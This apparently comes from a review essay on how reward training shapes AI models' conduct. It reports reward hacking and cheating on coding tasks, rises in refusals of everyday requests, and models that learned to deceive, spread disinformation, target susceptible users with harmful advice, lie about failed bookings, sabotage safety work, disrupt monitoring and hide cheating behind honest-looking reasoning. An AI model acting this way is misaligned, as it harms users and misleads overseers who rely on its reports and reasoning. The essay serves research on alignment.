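Companies are more likely to train a model to sell products than to play the prisoner's dilemma. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 audience members with different personalities, who each compared two messages and picked one.

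El and Zou tried two training methods. The first trained the model to imitate the messages that most of the audience preferred. The second, text feedback, also trained it to predict the audience members' comments on both messages. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

The best-known results are a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5%, disinformation by 188.6% and encouragement of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. But the sales and election figures each combine results from different training runs. The increase in sales came from Llama trained by imitation, and the increase in deceptive marketing came from Llama trained with text feedback. The gain in vote share also came from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populist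 rhetoric came from Qwen.

The table follows the same models through training with text feedback. An untrained copy would win half of its contests against the original model.

| Task | Model | Contests won against the original | Problem | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misleading pitches | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misleading pitches | 2.28% | 2.60% |
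| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% increase in deceptive marketing was Llama's, and it amounts to 0.32 percentage points, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 products. If each product had one pitch, the standard error of each rate is about half a percentage point, so chance could explain the increase. Chance is unlikely to explain the near tripling of Qwen's disinformation on social media. Misconduct also rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem measured, although Llama's social media posts became more accurate and won more often.

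Accuracy might suffer in this contest because the simulated customers compared the pitches without seeing the product descriptions, so an invented detail could help a pitch as much as a true one. The trained model once wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the description did not mention. The reward did not require pitches to match the product, whereas Meta's researchers had tied Cicero's messages in Diplomacy to its planned moves.

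El and Zou also showed people pairs of pitches, one written by Llama before training and one after. People preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, very close to its win rate with the simulated audience. The training therefore made the pitches more persuasive to real people, though the test did not measure how often anyone believed something false.

Populist rhetoric is a different kind of problem, because it need not be false. Training changed one campaign statement from praising a candidate as a defender of the Constitution to attacking the "radical progressive left". Some people think politicians should campaign this way, and others find it harmful. The training moved both models towards one side of that dispute, though neither the audience nor the developers set out to settle it.

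### Users who are easy to please

A chatbot talks to people one at a time and can adapt to each of them, unlike a model facing a simulated audience that votes as a group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval from simulated users, much as a company might train a chatbot on thumbs-up ratings. They started with a version of Llama that its developers had trained to be safe.

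At first, all the simulated users rewarded the model for telling them what they wanted to hear. Within a few rounds of training, it encouraged harmful plans, claimed that failed travel bookings had succeeded and agreed even more readily with extreme political opinions. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, also learned to behave this way.

Most real users would object to some of this behavior, so Williams and colleagues ran a version with therapy-style conversations in which only 2% of users responded well to harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users and encourage them harmfully, while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

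A simple calculation shows why training would favour targeting susceptible users. Suppose harmful encouragement earns one point of approval from a susceptible user and loses one point with anyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, a model that encourages everybody averages 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per conversation. A model that can identify the susceptible users and encourages only them averages 0.02 points. That average stays positive however small the susceptible group is.

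In the main experiment, the model could recognise susceptible users from background notes suggesting that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect also appeared without such explicit notes, when the two groups differed in other ways.

The targeting made the problem hard to detect. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same as the original. When a similarly trained model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, which could also mislead anyone reading that reasoning.

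Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. Even when these examples made up three quarters of the data, this did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. The second, using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of travelling.

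These experiments involved no real users, and the researchers chose feedback that would expose the problem. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people reward bad advice, which is plausible. This bias has the most clearly identifiable victims of any in this section. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversaries were rewarded for manipulating people, but this model was rewarded for approval and learned to identify the people whose approval was easiest to win.

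Models learn less reliably from a win at the end of a long game than from approval, which comes right after a message and can easily be linked to it. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models on games such as Werewolf and Avalon, in which some players are secretly on an opposing team. When the models were rewarded only for the final result, their average reward in Werewolf peaked at about 0.88 out of 1 but fell to 0.38 by the end of training.

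Rewarding particular skills worked better than rewarding only wins. One Qwen model's accuracy at identifying the players' hidden teams in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%, and other training taught models to steer votes. Developers who reward only winning may therefore get a model that is neither very good at the game nor very manipulative. If they add rewards for influence to improve its play, they also teach it a skill that it could use against people outside the game.

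### From cheating to wider misconduct

Selfishness in a dividing game is fairly similar to selfishness in the training game. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour from a narrow task to unrelated situations, and researchers disagree about how easily it happens.

The first striking evidence came from models trained to imitate examples rather than to win. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to imitate a programmer who gives users insecure code without telling them. In conversations unrelated to code, the models sometimes gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively or wrote that AI should enslave people. This behavior largely disappeared when the training examples included an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a computer security class. The models therefore seem to have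 learned something about the kind of assistant that would write such answers, as well as how to write them.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright et al., 2025) reports a similar effect with reinforcement learning. The researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, either through specially written documents or in its instructions. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, in which cheating could earn the reward. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to sabotage safety work, cooperate with malicious users and fake good behaviour.

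Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment in 2026 with four open models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families. When the instructions described ways to cheat, all four models learned to cheat under most settings. Misconduct beyond cheating appeared much less consistently. Even in the worst runs, its rate averaged about 4% to 6% across the tests, mostly from tests of whether a model would disrupt monitoring or frame a colleague.

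One run of the smallest Olmo model, which had learned about cheating from documents, framed a colleague in as many as 65% of cases. But a comparison model that had no opportunity to cheat also became slightly more prone to misconduct. In two of the four models, training on the documents increased misconduct before reinforcement learning began, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had not observed. Cheating for reward therefore cannot explain all the misconduct in the replication.

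Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov departed further from the original design in a 2026 study of Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model. They used varied coding tasks and did not teach the models to cheat beforehand. Both models found ways to cheat during training and also cheated on some new tasks. However, broader misconduct stayed near zero on the tests that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used, except on one monitoring test that Kimi had sometimes failed before training.

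| Study | Type of training | How the model learned about cheating | Wider misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | Imitation of insecure code | Not applicable | Broad |
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Rewards on Anthropic's coding tasks | From documents or instructions | Broad |
| UK AI Security Institute | Rewards on programming contest problems | From documents or instructions | Varied by model and run |
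| Yudelson and Ivanov | Rewards on many kinds of coding task | By discovery during training | Almost none |

### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that documents about cheating teach a model to treat cheating as a single trait, which the model may already associate with malicious characters in human writing. A model that finds individual tricks by chance might learn only the tricks. This explanation can't be complete, because MacDiarmid and colleagues also found wider misconduct when they described the cheating only in the instructions. Those descriptions may have had a similar effect to the documents, but no one has shown this.

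The variety of tasks may matter too. If a few tricks always work, a model may start cheating in general, whereas many different tasks may teach it separate techniques. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest this explanation, but they thought of it after seeing their results. They also acknowledge that longer or better-tuned training might have changed the models more.

Both of their models developed wider misconduct when the researchers trained them to imitate bad examples, as Betley and colleagues had done. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) offer a possible reason why imitation and reinforcement learning had different effects. They found that reinforcement learning tends to reach a solution close to the original model, measured by KL divergence, while imitation can move it much further away. However, their study concerned knowledge and skills, not values, and this distinction cannot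 explain why reinforcement learning caused broad misconduct at Anthropic.

What a model is told about cheating may also affect what it learns. MacDiarmid and colleagues reduced the spread from cheating to wider misconduct by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, so that cheating no longer meant disobedience. Yudelson and Ivanov told their model that cheating was unacceptable and a sign of misalignment. It briefly cheated less, then went back to cheating, and still showed no wider misconduct.

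These studies differ in their models, tasks, instructions and earlier safety training. To isolate the cause, researchers would have to change one of these at a time and repeat each version with several random seeds. Until they do, the evidence supports only the conclusion that learning to cheat can make a model misbehave more widely, but often doesn't.

The replication also found a problem with the KL penalty, which worked well in Diplomacy and StarCraft II. With a stronger penalty, one of the Olmo models more often cheated while writing reasoning that looked like an honest attempt at the problem. The penalty may have kept its written reasoning close to the original model's while the reward changed what the model did.

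Cheating matters even if it never spreads, because someone who relies on the work may believe the model solved the problem. Models also differ in how readily they learn to cheat. In the replication, both Olmo models learned to cheat when their only information about it came from the documents, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Yudelson and Ivanov found that Kimi was less inclined to cheat than GPT-OSS before training and never discovered how to cheat on one group of coding tasks.

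### Rewarding good conduct

Developers can also deliberately put values into the reward. Tennant and colleagues trained a language model in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with rewards based on two moral theories. The utilitarian reward was the sum of both players' payoffs. The deontological reward was a penalty for breaking a rule against defecting on a partner who had just cooperated.

With the payoffs that Piche and colleagues used, the utilitarian reward would favour cooperation in every case. If the partner cooperates, the players' combined payoff is 6 when the agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the partner defects, the totals are 5 and 2. An agent trained on this reward should therefore keep cooperating with a partner who exploits it. The deontological penalty is also recognisably moral, but it applies only after a partner has cooperated, so it leaves the agent free to defend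 itself by defecting.

Tennant and colleagues found that moral rewards could make a model unlearn a selfish strategy, and that some of the strategies it learned carried over to other games. Further training can therefore reverse the effects of a narrow reward within games of this kind, but this is little evidence of how a model would behave in ordinary conversation.

OpenAI tested a much broader version in 2026. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues wrote conversations to test fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. They replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded the model for showing the traits. A comparison model received the same amount of training on only the usual data.

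The model trained with the added conversations scored higher on 44 of 53 other tests, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three. To find out whether the conversations or the reward caused the improvement, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. That model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they compared, while the model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on seven.

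In a stricter experiment, all the added conversations concerned health. The resulting model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, for example, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Good conduct therefore seems to spread beyond the subject it was trained on, much as Betley and colleagues found for bad conduct.

This need not conflict with Yudelson and Ivanov's finding that a habit of cheating hardly spread. The health training covered a narrow subject, but it rewarded honesty and caution directly, and some of the tests measured closely related qualities, as Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge. Yudelson and Ivanov rewarded success at coding tasks, which gave the model no guidance on how to treat people.

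Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behavior worsened in other areas. On a test of general misconduct, the score fell by 0.36 for a model without reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial traits. The researchers did not repeat this experiment with their usual comparison model, so the protection may come from reinforcement learning in general.

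The improvements came with more refusals. The model trained on beneficial traits refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the comparison model. Many of those requests were risky, so refusing could be appropriate, and when both models answered, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. But refusals also rose from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. OpenAI chose the fifteen traits, and the researchers write that the values of advanced AI should depend on wider public deliberation. Another developer could reasonably accept less caution in order to answer more ordinary requests.
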